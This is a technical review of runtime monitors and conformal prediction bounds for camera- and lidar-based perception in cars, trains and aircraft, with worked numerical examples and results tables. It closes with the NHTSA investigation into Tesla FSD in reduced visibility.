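A threshold may also fail in new surroundings. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested this on surveillance video instead of driving scenes. It calibrated a detector on the ordinary frames of one collection and applied it to the others, using embeddings from CLIP, DINOv2 and two older networks. The thresholds failed across collections, partly because the share of abnormal frames varied from 5.9% to 82%. A car maker that calibrates in one city and sells in another would probably have similar trouble, though cameras on moving cars may behave differently from fixed ones.

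Speed has become less of an obstacle, at least on large computers. On an NVIDIA A40, a graphics card for data centers, the smaller CLIP models processed about 63 full-size frames a second. The version of Grounding DINO in the table processed 16, about half of what a 30-frame-per-second camera delivers. Keser and colleagues suggest skipping frames or shrinking them, but skipping delays the alarm and shrinking removes pixels from small and distant objects.

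### Marking the strange part of the frame

Unlike a single alarm for the whole frame, a pixel map can show where a strange object is. *AD4AD* (2026) recommends such maps because they can direct a driver's attention to the object. It compares eight detectors on AnoVox, a dataset built for road anomalies, using image networks of different sizes, including some small enough for a car's computer. The detectors learn only from normal scenes, so nobody has to list the possible hazards beforehand. The paper's examples for one detector include both failures and successes.

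Keser and colleagues prefer one decision per frame because pixel maps produce many false alarms. A 2048 × 1024 frame has about 2.1 million pixels, so a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary pixel in 10,000 marks about 210 in every frame. Errors usually occur in neighboring pixels, so they form small patches that look like objects.

*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) shows how much results depend on which part of the image is scored. Its pixel detector, based on DINOv2, reached an average precision of 87.46% under the standard procedure, which counts only pixels on the road. Average precision summarizes, across all thresholds, how many flagged pixels are truly anomalous. Outside the road region, the detectors raised numerous false alarms. A car cannot ignore that area, since a child about to run into the street may still be on the sidewalk. On an NVIDIA Orin, a small computer for vehicles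 and robots, the listed processing times range from 13 milliseconds to half a second per frame, depending on the configuration.

### Questions to a vision-language model

Other researchers skip the density model and ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, whether the scene looks dangerous. Such a model might recognize that a mattress on a car roof is about to fall, a hazard that is hard to express as a distance between embeddings.

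In the tests of *SENSE-VAD* (2026), the model classified every frame as dangerous, so it caught 100% of the anomalies but had a false alarm rate of 100%. When asked what the scene contained, it mentioned the relevant road users in 81.2% of anomalous frames and 79.5% of normal ones. It could describe the people and vehicles but did not identify what made their behavior unusual.

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a model that checked the scene once or twice a second gave more useful answers. It caught about 77% of the hazards and had an F1 score of 50.8%. F1 combines the share of hazards caught with the share of alarms that are right, so these figures imply that only about 38% of the alarms were right. The study's targets for use in a car are at least 90% and 80%.

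Compressing the model's weights to a four-bit format called NF4, so that it fits a smaller computer, cut the share of hazards caught in video to 10.6%, while an eight-bit format kept it at about 77%. Even if the model checks twice a second, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 meters between checks. The study concludes that such an observer must not be a car's only safety layer until it meets the target for hazards caught.

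## Confidence bounds for detected objects and steering (2022 to 2026)

Monitors for whole frames no longer provide the conformal bound on prediction errors because no fixed list of labels can describe a street. Researchers can keep the bound by applying it to something smaller than a scene, such as the distance to the car ahead, a steering angle or the edges of a box around one pedestrian. These outputs are numbers, so the monitor returns a range of values instead of a set of labels.

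### From a set of labels to a range of numbers

For a numerical output, the simplest nonconformity score is the size of the error, |f(x) − y|, where f(x) is the network's estimate and y is the true value. Engineers compute this score for each of the n calibration examples and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The margin q is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The prediction interval for a new input runs from f(x) − q to f(x) + q. It misses the true value with probability at most ε, by the same ranking argument as for labels.

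Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and its errors on 19 calibration images are, in meters:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 3.1

With ε = 0.1, the rank is 18 and q is 2.0 meters, so an estimate of 40 meters becomes an interval from 38 to 42 meters. With ε = 0.05, q rises to 3.1 meters. For any smaller ε, the rank would be 20, which exceeds the number of scores (19), so the interval would be infinitely long.

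This margin is the same whether the car ahead is 10 meters away in sunshine or 80 meters away in spray. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) compare it with a scaled version, which divides each calibration error by σ(x), the network's estimate of its uncertainty. The margin for a new input is then q × σ(x). If q is 2.4, an image with a σ of 0.5 meters gets a margin of 1.2 meters, and one with a σ of 2 meters gets 4.8 meters. The average bound holds even if σ(x) is a poor estimate, but the margins are then too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

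A steering network could instead learn to output a low and a high angle, a technique called quantile regression. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) use it for the edges of boxes in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*. The score is the distance by which the true value falls outside the range, and it is negative for values inside. If the network outputs a range from −2° to 4° and calibration gives a q of 0.7°, the interval becomes −2.7° to 4.7°. If the network's ranges are usually too wide, q is negative and the interval shrinks.

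A steering interval is harder to use than a distance interval. To be cautious, a planner can assume the car ahead is at the near end of its distance interval, but neither end of a steering interval is safer in general. The "true" angle in the calibration data is also only the angle a driver chose. At a fork where half the drivers steered 20° left and half 20° right, an interval that covers most of them also contains 0°, which leads straight into the divider. The bound covers how often the interval contains the driver's angle, not whether every angle inside it is safe.

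### Adding a margin to a box

An object detector is a network that finds objects in an image and outputs the four coordinates of a rectangular box around each, along with a probability for each class and a confidence score. The software discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. Conformal object detection then moves the edges of the remaining boxes outward by a calibrated margin.

De Grancey and colleagues did this in 2022 for pedestrians seen from a vehicle. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to images taken from the front of a train. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), by the same group, compares several ways to set the margin.

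Calibration starts by pairing each true box with a predicted one. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In the railway work, a prediction counted as a match if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.3.

The four edges need a joint bound because, if each had its own 10% error rate, up to 40% of boxes could have at least one edge outside its bound. De Grancey and colleagues calibrated each edge at ε/4, which is safe but often makes the margins wider than necessary. Andéol and colleagues replaced the four scores with one, the largest error on any side. If a true box extends beyond its prediction by 3 pixels on the left, 1 at the top and 6 at the bottom, its score is 6. They calibrated this single score at ε and moved all four edges by the result.

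The margin can be a number of pixels or a share of the box's width and height. Adding ten pixels to each side doubles the width of a box around a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide, but widens the box around a pedestrian 200 pixels wide by only a tenth. De Grancey and colleagues preferred pixels because a proportional margin around a nearby pedestrian would be too large to be useful.

### Coverage per box or per image

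Even if 90% of enlarged boxes are right, many images of a busy street can contain at least one wrong box. If an image contains eight objects and the errors are independent, all eight boxes are right only 43% of the time. De Grancey and colleagues instead treated the whole image as one example and defined its score as the smallest margin at which the enlarged boxes fully cover at least 75% of its true boxes.

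Andéol and colleagues tested both on 3,414 frames from 41 videos of French railway lines, with a target of 90% coverage. They kept frames at least five seconds apart so that the same signal would not fill the dataset. The table lists results for pixel margins. "Stretch" is the square root of the ratio of the enlarged box's area to the original box's area, so a stretch of 1.5 means sides roughly 1.5 times as long. Average precision is higher when a detector misses fewer signals and draws fewer false boxes.

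| Detector | Average precision | Stretch, per box | Coverage, per box | Stretch, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, as downloaded | 0.23 | 1.35 | 93% | No margin is enough |
| DETR, as downloaded | 0.29 | 1.81 | 99% | No margin is enough |
| DiffusionDet, as downloaded | 0.45 | 1.53 | 92% | 9.83 |
| YOLOv5m, trained further on signals | 0.36 | 1.33 | 94% | 25.96 |
| DETR, trained further on signals | 0.42 | 1.61 | 95% | 7.74 |

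The least precise detector needed almost the smallest margin when judged per box, because the few boxes it drew were accurate and the calibration ignored the signals it missed. The per-image score counts those misses. If a detector draws no box in more than a tenth of the images that contain signals, no margin can reach 90%, because those images have no box to enlarge. The two finite margins at the bottom of the table are also of little use. For example, with a stretch of 26, a signal 20 pixels wide gets a box about 520 pixels wide in an image of 1280 × 720.

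### Carrying class uncertainty into the box

A railway monitor handles one class of object, but a car's must handle many. Different classes need different margins around their bounding boxes. Suppose calibration gives a margin of 12 pixels for cars and 30 for trucks. If the detector mistakes a truck for a car, the truck's box gets the 12-pixel margin and the guarantee for trucks fails.

Timans and colleagues solve this in two steps. A conformal classifier first produces a set of labels that, for each class, contains the true label at least 99% of the time. The monitor then uses the largest margin of any class in the set. For an object that could be a car or a truck, it uses 30 pixels, even if "car" is the more probable label.

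They multiply the two rates to get a combined guarantee of 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1%, which requires the two kinds of error to be independent. Ries and colleagues object that a distant or half-hidden object is harder both to classify and to locate, but they show that the guarantee still holds if the two successes tend to occur together. The dispute hardly matters at these settings, because adding the two error rates, which is valid under any dependence, gives a total error of at most 11% and so a guarantee of 89%.

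Timans and colleagues tested detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, on COCO itself and on two sets of street scenes, Cityscapes and BDD100k. The two-step method reached its targets on all three, with label sets that averaged at most four classes. When they used only the detector's top label as the label set, it missed the true class too often.

In a separate test of the box step on COCO, they compared conformal intervals with the uncertainty estimates of two popular alternatives. The target was for the intervals to contain all four true edges of a box 90% of the time. Intervals from an ensemble of five detectors did so 21% of the time, and those from a detector trained to predict its own variance did so 8% of the time. Conformal intervals reached 88% with the same type of detector as the ensemble, but their average width was 55 pixels, compared with 12 for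 the ensemble.

The test also compared one-sided margins with those of Andéol and colleagues. Timans and colleagues report that their intervals are equally valid and slightly narrower, at 85 pixels against 88. But their coverage was also lower, at 88% against 91%, which could explain the whole difference in width.

A fixed pixel margin failed more often on large objects in BDD100k because it was too small for them. Scaling the margin by the disagreement within an ensemble spread coverage more evenly across object sizes. This improvement was observed in experiments but isn't guaranteed, because the guarantee holds for each class, not for each size.

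### Results on driving images in 2026

An ensemble multiplies the computing load, so Ries and colleagues scaled the margins with a variance that a single detector learns to predict. They trained one model on each of two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD, and also ran the BDD model on a third, CODA. IoU in the table compares the true box with the enlarged one, so higher values mean less wasted space.

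| Dataset | Coverage, fixed margin | Coverage, scaled margin | IoU, fixed margin | IoU, scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

These coverage figures look low because Ries and colleagues set an error rate of 10% for each edge, which guarantees only 60% coverage for a whole box. Still, in most of these tests, more than a quarter of the boxes did not contain the true box. An engineer who wants 90% coverage per box would have to set an error rate of 2.5% per edge and accept larger boxes. The boxes on BDD were already large, since an enlarged box with an IoU of 43% has about 2.3 times the area of the true box it contains.

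Ries and colleagues say that scaling makes boxes tighter without sacrificing coverage, but coverage fell by two or three points in every row of their table. The best evidence for scaling is another test on KITTI, which added label sets and allowed 5% errors per edge. Coverage was then 88% with or without scaling, and scaling raised the IoU from 59% to 70%. A car would most need protection against wrong labels when its detector is less certain of the classes, as it was on BDD and CODA. Ries and colleagues did not run this test on those datasets because the label sets would have been larger and the boxes too wide.

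The CODA test is also easier than driving into unfamiliar conditions. The detector was trained on BDD, but the margins were calibrated on boxes from CODA, so they already reflected the new conditions. A car that entered such conditions unexpectedly would still use margins calibrated on the old ones.

Researchers have also applied conformal boxes outside roads and railways. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies them to runways. *TriCCOT* (2026), a detector for objects in space, adjusts the box before a second network classifies its contents, because a box that cuts off part of a satellite may remove the detail that identifies it. TriCCOT calibrates each edge separately, so it can also correct a detector that tends to draw its boxes too far to one side.

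### Bounding an average loss

Full coverage treats a box that misses one pixel of a pedestrian like a box that misses half of them. Conformal risk control replaces this yes-or-no error with a loss, a number that measures how bad the error is. A single setting λ, such as the margin around every box, controls how cautious the output is. The method requires that the loss never rises as λ grows and never exceeds a known maximum B. With L_i(λ) for the loss on calibration image i, it chooses the smallest λ for which

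[L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The expected loss on a new image is then at most ε. The new image's loss is unknown, so the method uses B, the largest possible loss, in its place. If engineers knew the actual loss, they could choose the smallest λ that brings the average over all n + 1 images down to ε. Each image is equally likely to be the new one, so the new image's expected loss would be at most ε. Using B instead can only make λ larger, which can only lower the loss. When the loss is 1 for a missed true value and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

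Suppose the loss is the average share of each object's area that lies outside the enlarged boxes, so B = 1. Engineers have 99 calibration images and accept an expected loss of 10%:

| Margin | Average loss on 99 images | Value in the formula | Low enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 17% | 17.8% | No |
| 5 pixels | 12% | 12.9% | No |
| 10 pixels | 9% | 9.9% | Yes |
| 15 pixels | 6% | 6.9% | Yes, but larger than needed |

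They would choose 10 pixels. The same calculation works for segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. There, λ could lower the probability threshold for marking a pixel as "pedestrian", and the loss could be the share of true pedestrian pixels left unmarked.

In the railway tests, Andéol and colleagues found that a milder loss made the boxes much smaller. DiffusionDet's boxes needed a stretch of 9.83 to cover three quarters of the signals in 90% of images. They needed 3.22 to limit the average share of signals not fully covered to 10%, and 1.56 to limit the average share of missed area to 10%.

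The smaller boxes have a weaker guarantee. An average loss of 5% could mean that every box misses 5% of its object, which hardly matters, or that the detector misses every object in 5% of images and covers those in the rest perfectly. An engineer concerned about the second case has to choose a loss that penalizes it more heavily.

### The object without a box

Per-box guarantees apply only to objects that the detector found. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and its enlarged boxes fully contain 90% of those, it has correctly bounded 72% of all pedestrians. Timans and colleagues state this limitation of their own guarantee. For a car, missing a pedestrian is more dangerous than slightly misplacing a box, because the planner can allow for a small position error but gets no signal to slow down for a pedestrian the detector missed.

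One response is to lower the confidence threshold until the detector rarely draws too few boxes. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, calibrate this threshold first and then the margins and label sets. Using the same calibration images for both steps causes a statistical difficulty, which they solve with two thresholds. In operation, the detector uses the lower threshold, which keeps more boxes. They calibrate the margins with the higher one, which keeps fewer, so the margins are large enough for a detector that draws fewer boxes than the real one.

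The experiments used 2,500 COCO images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With the DETR detector, a target of at least as many boxes as true objects in 98% of images required an average of 26.4 boxes per image. A looser target, an average shortfall of at most 2% of the objects, required 18.9. The boxes grew by a factor of 1.06 under a 5% limit on the missed share of each object's area, and by a factor of 1.58 under a 5% limit on the share of objects not fully covered. The measured losses were 5.1% and 4.9%, respectively.

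A detector can predict enough boxes but put them in the wrong places. In an image with nine parked cars and a child, ten boxes on the cars meet the count even if none is near the child. The later step partly corrects this by pairing every true object with a predicted box, so a missed child adds to the average loss unless an enlarged box covers her. But she is only one of ten objects, and an average loss of 5% still allows some misses like this. The guarantee also does not limit boxes drawn where there is no object, which could make a car brake for obstacles that do not exist.

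### Watching the detector's internal values

Other researchers look for signs of missed objects inside the detector itself. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) does this for a lidar detector. Its monitor leaves the detector unchanged and reads its activations, the numbers that the detector's internal layers compute for each frame.

A layer produces many channels, each a grid of values laid over the scene. TRIM reduces every channel to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version reads two early layers with 384 channels in total, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network takes these summaries for the last four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector has just missed something. It uses several frames because occlusion and sparse sensor returns often build up over time.

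Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on 560 scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset, and tested it on 150 others. They counted a frame as an error if any road user up to 50 meters ahead and within 5.5 meters to either side had no matching detection within 3 meters. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 were errors. An AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarm rate when catching 95% of error frames |
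|---|---|---|
| Low detector confidence, one frame | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Low detector confidence, four frames | 0.423 | 95.9% |
| Distance to the 50 nearest ordinary training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM's network, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score. TRIM may benefit from the same pattern by flagging crowded scenes as risky. Comparing TRIM with a monitor that only counts detected objects would show how much of its performance comes from flagging crowded scenes, but the tests did not include such a monitor.

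Using several frames gives a real but small gain with both two and three layers, though the reported variation covers only repeated training and not the choice of scenes. The headline result is slightly optimistic because it comes from the best of seven layer combinations on the test scenes. TRIM can also make predictions for frames shortly after the current one. A three-layer version had an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame and 0.687 for a frame 1.5 seconds later. Part of the performance on the later frame may come from objects that the detector was already missing.

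TRIM raises too many false alarms to be used by itself. To catch 80% of the error frames, it must also flag 50% of the ordinary ones. On the test set, that would mean about 730 correct alarms and 2,560 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be correct. Its final network takes only 0.16 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a supporting signal for a larger system, not as a safety mechanism of its own.

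TRIM offers no statistical guarantee. Engineers could add one through conformal calibration, using TRIM's scores on known error frames to set a threshold that catches at least 95% of future error frames, provided the future frames are exchangeable with the known ones. The false alarm rate would still be around 76%, because calibration sets the threshold but doesn't make the scores better at distinguishing errors from correct frames.

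### From a perception bound to a control decision

A controller can use a prediction interval by choosing an action that is safe for every value in it. In the distance example, the car ahead is between 38 and 42 meters away, so the controller plans for 38. Assume the car ahead is standing still, and the controlled car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared. It can stop within 38 meters from about 71 km/h. Without the margin, the controller would plan for 40 meters and allow about 73 km/h, so the 2-meter margin lowers the speed by only about 2 km/h. A 10-meter margin would lower it to about 62 km/h.

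Steering works the same way if the network estimates the car's position in the lane and conventional software chooses the angle. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 meters wide has 0.85 meters on each side. With a margin of 0.2 meters on the estimated position, the controller must assume it has only 0.65 meters on each side. Estimating position avoids the problem at the fork, because the interval describes only where the car is, and software that has information about the road chooses the direction.

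For longer maneuvers, the controller needs a prediction of how close the car will come to an obstacle over the next few seconds. Cairoli and colleagues describe monitors that predict this from the system's current state, such as its position, heading and speed. They write the safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how values change over time. This logic can be used to check whether a path meets the requirement and to calculate how far the path could shift before the requirement failed. For a rule such as "stay out of these two circles", that distance is the smallest clearance along the path.

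Verification software can compute the clearance from a model of the system, but it is usually too slow to run while the system is moving. Cairoli and colleagues train a network to approximate the software's output and use conformal prediction to bound the network's error. If the network predicts a clearance of 1.2 meters and the error bound is 0.3 meters, the monitor can use 0.9 meters as the minimum clearance at the chosen error rate.

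This bound takes a state as input, but a camera supplies only an interval of possible positions. A position error of half a meter can change the clearance by more or less than half a meter, because the controller steers differently from a different starting point. The safe procedure is to find the smallest clearance over all positions in the interval. The combined error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the perception bound and the clearance bound, so two rates of 5% give at most 10%. The clearance bound must also hold for the whole interval at once, which a guarantee that holds only on average over typical states does not ensure.

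### From one frame to a safe drive

A bound on the error rate for each frame does not limit the chance of an error during a drive. At ten images a second, ten seconds of driving contain 100 frames, and with ε = 0.05 per frame, the error rates add up to 500%, which gives no useful bound. To keep the chance of any error in those ten seconds below 5%, engineers would have to set ε = 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 calibration examples. For an hour of driving, they would need about 720,000.

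Engineers can instead treat each drive as a single example and use its largest perception error as the score. With 199 recorded drives and ε = 0.05, the margin is the tenth-largest score. The probability that this margin covers the error in every frame of a new drive of the same length is at least 95%, however strongly neighboring frames depend on each other. The margin is wider under this method because the worst error in a drive is much larger than a typical one.

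Both calculations assume that the new drive resembles the calibration drives, but the controller can break this assumption. Once the controller uses the margin, the car may slow down earlier or keep farther from the curb, so its camera records different images. Collecting new drives with the new controller gives a new margin, which changes the driving again. To avoid this, engineers can try to bound the error at every position the car might reach, but they must then assume that the error changes only gradually between tested positions.

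A safe trajectory also depends on conditions that perception bounds don't cover. The car model must accurately represent braking and road grip. The controller must account for movement between frames and for computation time. The detector must put a box around every relevant object, because an accurate distance to the car ahead doesn't account for an undetected cyclist beside it. There must also be a single action that is safe for every state in the interval. If the position margin in the lane example grew to 0.9 meters, the car might already be over either line, and no steering angle would be safe in both cases.

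## From alarm to safe action, and how well monitors predict failure (2020 to 2026)

An alarm makes a car safer only if it tends to come when the car is in danger and leaves enough time to respond. A monitor that scores well at spotting unfamiliar images may still fail on either count. In the simulated attacks with painted road lines, for example, many alarms came during drives that ended without a crash.

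### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should detect. Some want an alarm for every input that differs from the training data, because engineers have no evidence of how the network behaves on such inputs. Hodge and colleagues accept that a system can handle an unknown situation safely. But the system's safety case assumes certain operating conditions, so nobody can guarantee its safety outside them.

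Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, reply that the purpose of a monitor is to stop wrong outputs. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. In out-of-model-scope detection, a perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others. The scope is specific to one network, so retraining the network changes which inputs the monitor should reject, whereas the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs depends only on the training data.

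Suppose a car records 1,000 frames, 100 of them in unfamiliar conditions. The network is wrong on 30 of those and on 45 of the 900 familiar frames. A perfect novelty detector flags all the unfamiliar frames and no others:

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (unfamiliar frame) | 30 | 70 |
| No alarm (familiar frame) | 45 | 855 |

This detector correctly classifies every frame as familiar or unfamiliar, yet it misses 45 of the network's 75 errors, and 70 of its 100 alarms occur when the network is right. The alarms are still somewhat informative, since the network errs on 30% of unfamiliar frames and only 5% of familiar ones.

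Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A benchmark that counts all the brightened images as unfamiliar rewards a monitor for rejecting those from the first step, even though the network still classified most of them correctly.

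Engineers can test whether a monitor predicts errors only on labeled images, and they have labels only for conditions they thought to include. A network may also be right about one foggy image by luck and wrong about the next. So although error is the better target for comparing monitors in a test, novelty is still a good reason for caution in conditions that no test has covered.

### Errors that a perfect novelty detector misses

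Guérin and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with distortions such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks. Using two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

They first simulated a perfect novelty detector by giving it the answers. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, its median recall for network errors was below 93%, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of those scenarios. It missed even more in the scenarios with distortions and attacks.

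The share of missed errors could be far higher on a road, because it depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network errs on 5% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect novelty detector misses the 500 on familiar images, or about 5% of the total. If only one road image in 1,000 shows a new class, the network makes about 500 errors on familiar images and 10 on new ones in every 10,000 images. The same detector then misses about 98% of the errors.

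Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently at detecting novel inputs than at detecting the network's errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the internal values that a network computes for its training images and rejects any input whose values fall outside them. It clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor from a novelty benchmark could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

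Monitors normally learn from a network's misclassified training images as examples of safe input, and Guérin and colleagues propose removing those images. One network misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. Removing the misclassified images raised the average recall of a basic version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but the change adds no computation while the car is driving. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges a monitor by how well it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar.

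### Three kinds of monitor on a runway approach

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, combine the monitoring approaches in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). Their test case is an aircraft that uses a camera and an object detector to find the runway during landing.

Three monitors check each image in turn. The first checks the aircraft's position and angles against the limits for the approach, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10°. The second measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects images with values at the extremes of the training data. The third works like Outside-the-Box and examines the detector's internal values for each runway it finds, so it runs after the detector.

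Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway in the same part of the data. They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had never seen. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box, and a box had to reach an IoU of 0.7 to count as correct. The detector got 20.2% of the images wrong. The percentages below follow from the published results:

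| Monitor | Wrong images caught | Correct images rejected | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The first two monitors barely beat chance at finding errors. Their alarms were correct 22% and 21% of the time, compared with the 20.2% expected from rejecting images at random. The monitor of internal values did better but missed four in five errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other because their gains nearly add up. This is weak evidence, because gains from unrelated random alarms would add up in much the same way.

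The comparison puts the approach monitor at a disadvantage because that monitor is meant to enforce limits. The designers may want an alarm when an aircraft is outside the permitted approach, even if the detector has found the runway.

Dario and colleagues also distorted the test images. The monitor of approach conditions cannot detect this, because the aircraft's position stays the same. The table gives four of the 15 cases:

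| Distortion | Images the detector got wrong | Image properties: wrong images caught | Image properties: correct images rejected | Internal values: wrong images caught | Internal values: correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

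In dense fog, the image-property monitor caught nearly every error by rejecting nearly every image, though the detector was still right on 71% of them. In light fog and medium blur, the monitor rejected images the detector got right more often than images it got wrong. An aircraft with this monitor would effectively lose its runway detector in fog. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for degraded images like these because they are rare, which is more plausible for sensor noise than for fog.

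The monitor of internal values did worst in strong noise, where it caught 6% of the errors. It examines only the boxes that the detector has drawn, so it probably did badly because the detector often drew none. Dario and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of monitor still reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term "out-of-model-scope" differently, to describe an input for which the network's internal representation lacks the features its output normally relies on. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists this internal representation as something to monitor, along with inputs and outputs. Checking for the missing features could catch an ordinary-looking image that produces a confident but unsupported answer. A network can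 still make an error when the right features are present, so this monitor needs the same test against actual errors.

### From a wrong output to a crash

A single wrong output often does no harm. If a steering network turns slightly too far on one frame, it can correct itself on the next. But several small errors in the same direction can take the car off the road, even if each would pass a test on recorded images. Hodge and colleagues criticize studies that treat a detector's recall or accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%.

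Closed-loop tests address this by letting the network drive and recording whether the car leaves its lane or crashes. SelfOracle, which Andrea Stocco and colleagues presented in 2020, was an early failure predictor for such tests. Like the VAE monitor for the braking test, it uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error. It fits a probability distribution to the errors from normal driving, then sets the alarm threshold to match a false alarm rate chosen by developers. In the Udacity driving simulator, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds in advance.

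Six seconds would be more than enough time to stop a car traveling at 50 km/h, which takes about 2.5 seconds if the car reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared. But six seconds was the longest warning, and a one-second warning would only reduce the speed of the impact.

The detection rate also depends on how early an alarm can come and still count as a prediction. Suppose a monitor raises alarms at random, once every 30 seconds on average. If an alarm counts when it comes within six seconds before a crash, the monitor predicts 18% of crashes by chance. With a 30-second window, it predicts 63%. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the window length and the false alarm rate.

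Testing a monitor is harder once the car responds to its alarms. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, it is unclear whether the alarm prevented a crash or was needless. To find out, testers can run the same drive twice in a simulator, with and without the response. Comparing the runs also reveals crashes caused by the response, such as when the car stops suddenly in front of a truck.

### Handing control to the driver

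Asking the driver to take over requires no second automated system, but it takes time. The monitor has to detect the problem, the car has to issue a warning, and the driver has to look up, understand the scene and act. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car must begin a minimum-risk maneuver if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 meters in ten seconds.

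During those ten seconds, the system has to keep driving with perception that its monitor may have just flagged as unreliable. An alarm that comes only after the camera images have become unusable is too late for this kind of handover, so the monitor would have to detect worsening conditions while perception is still good enough to keep driving.

A driver-assistance system is designed without such an interval because the driver is supposed to supervise it at all times. This design assumes that drivers keep watching the road and notice when the system can no longer handle the situation.

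### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether a monitor of camera quality failed in Tesla cars already on the road. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies only on cameras to detect what is ahead. Tesla began to move away from radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is meant to recognize when poor visibility degrades the camera images and warn the driver.

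NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes and closed the first stage on March 18, 2026. Its closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

The agency used Tesla's answers to identify more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The warning and the perception system therefore failed in the same crashes, as expected if both depend on the same degraded images.

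The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the detection software. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla has also claimed that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting," eliminates the glare problem. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced it or which cars had it.

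The investigation is now an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that it covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage. According to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which draws on Reuters, the agency is also examining whether six other crashes are related.

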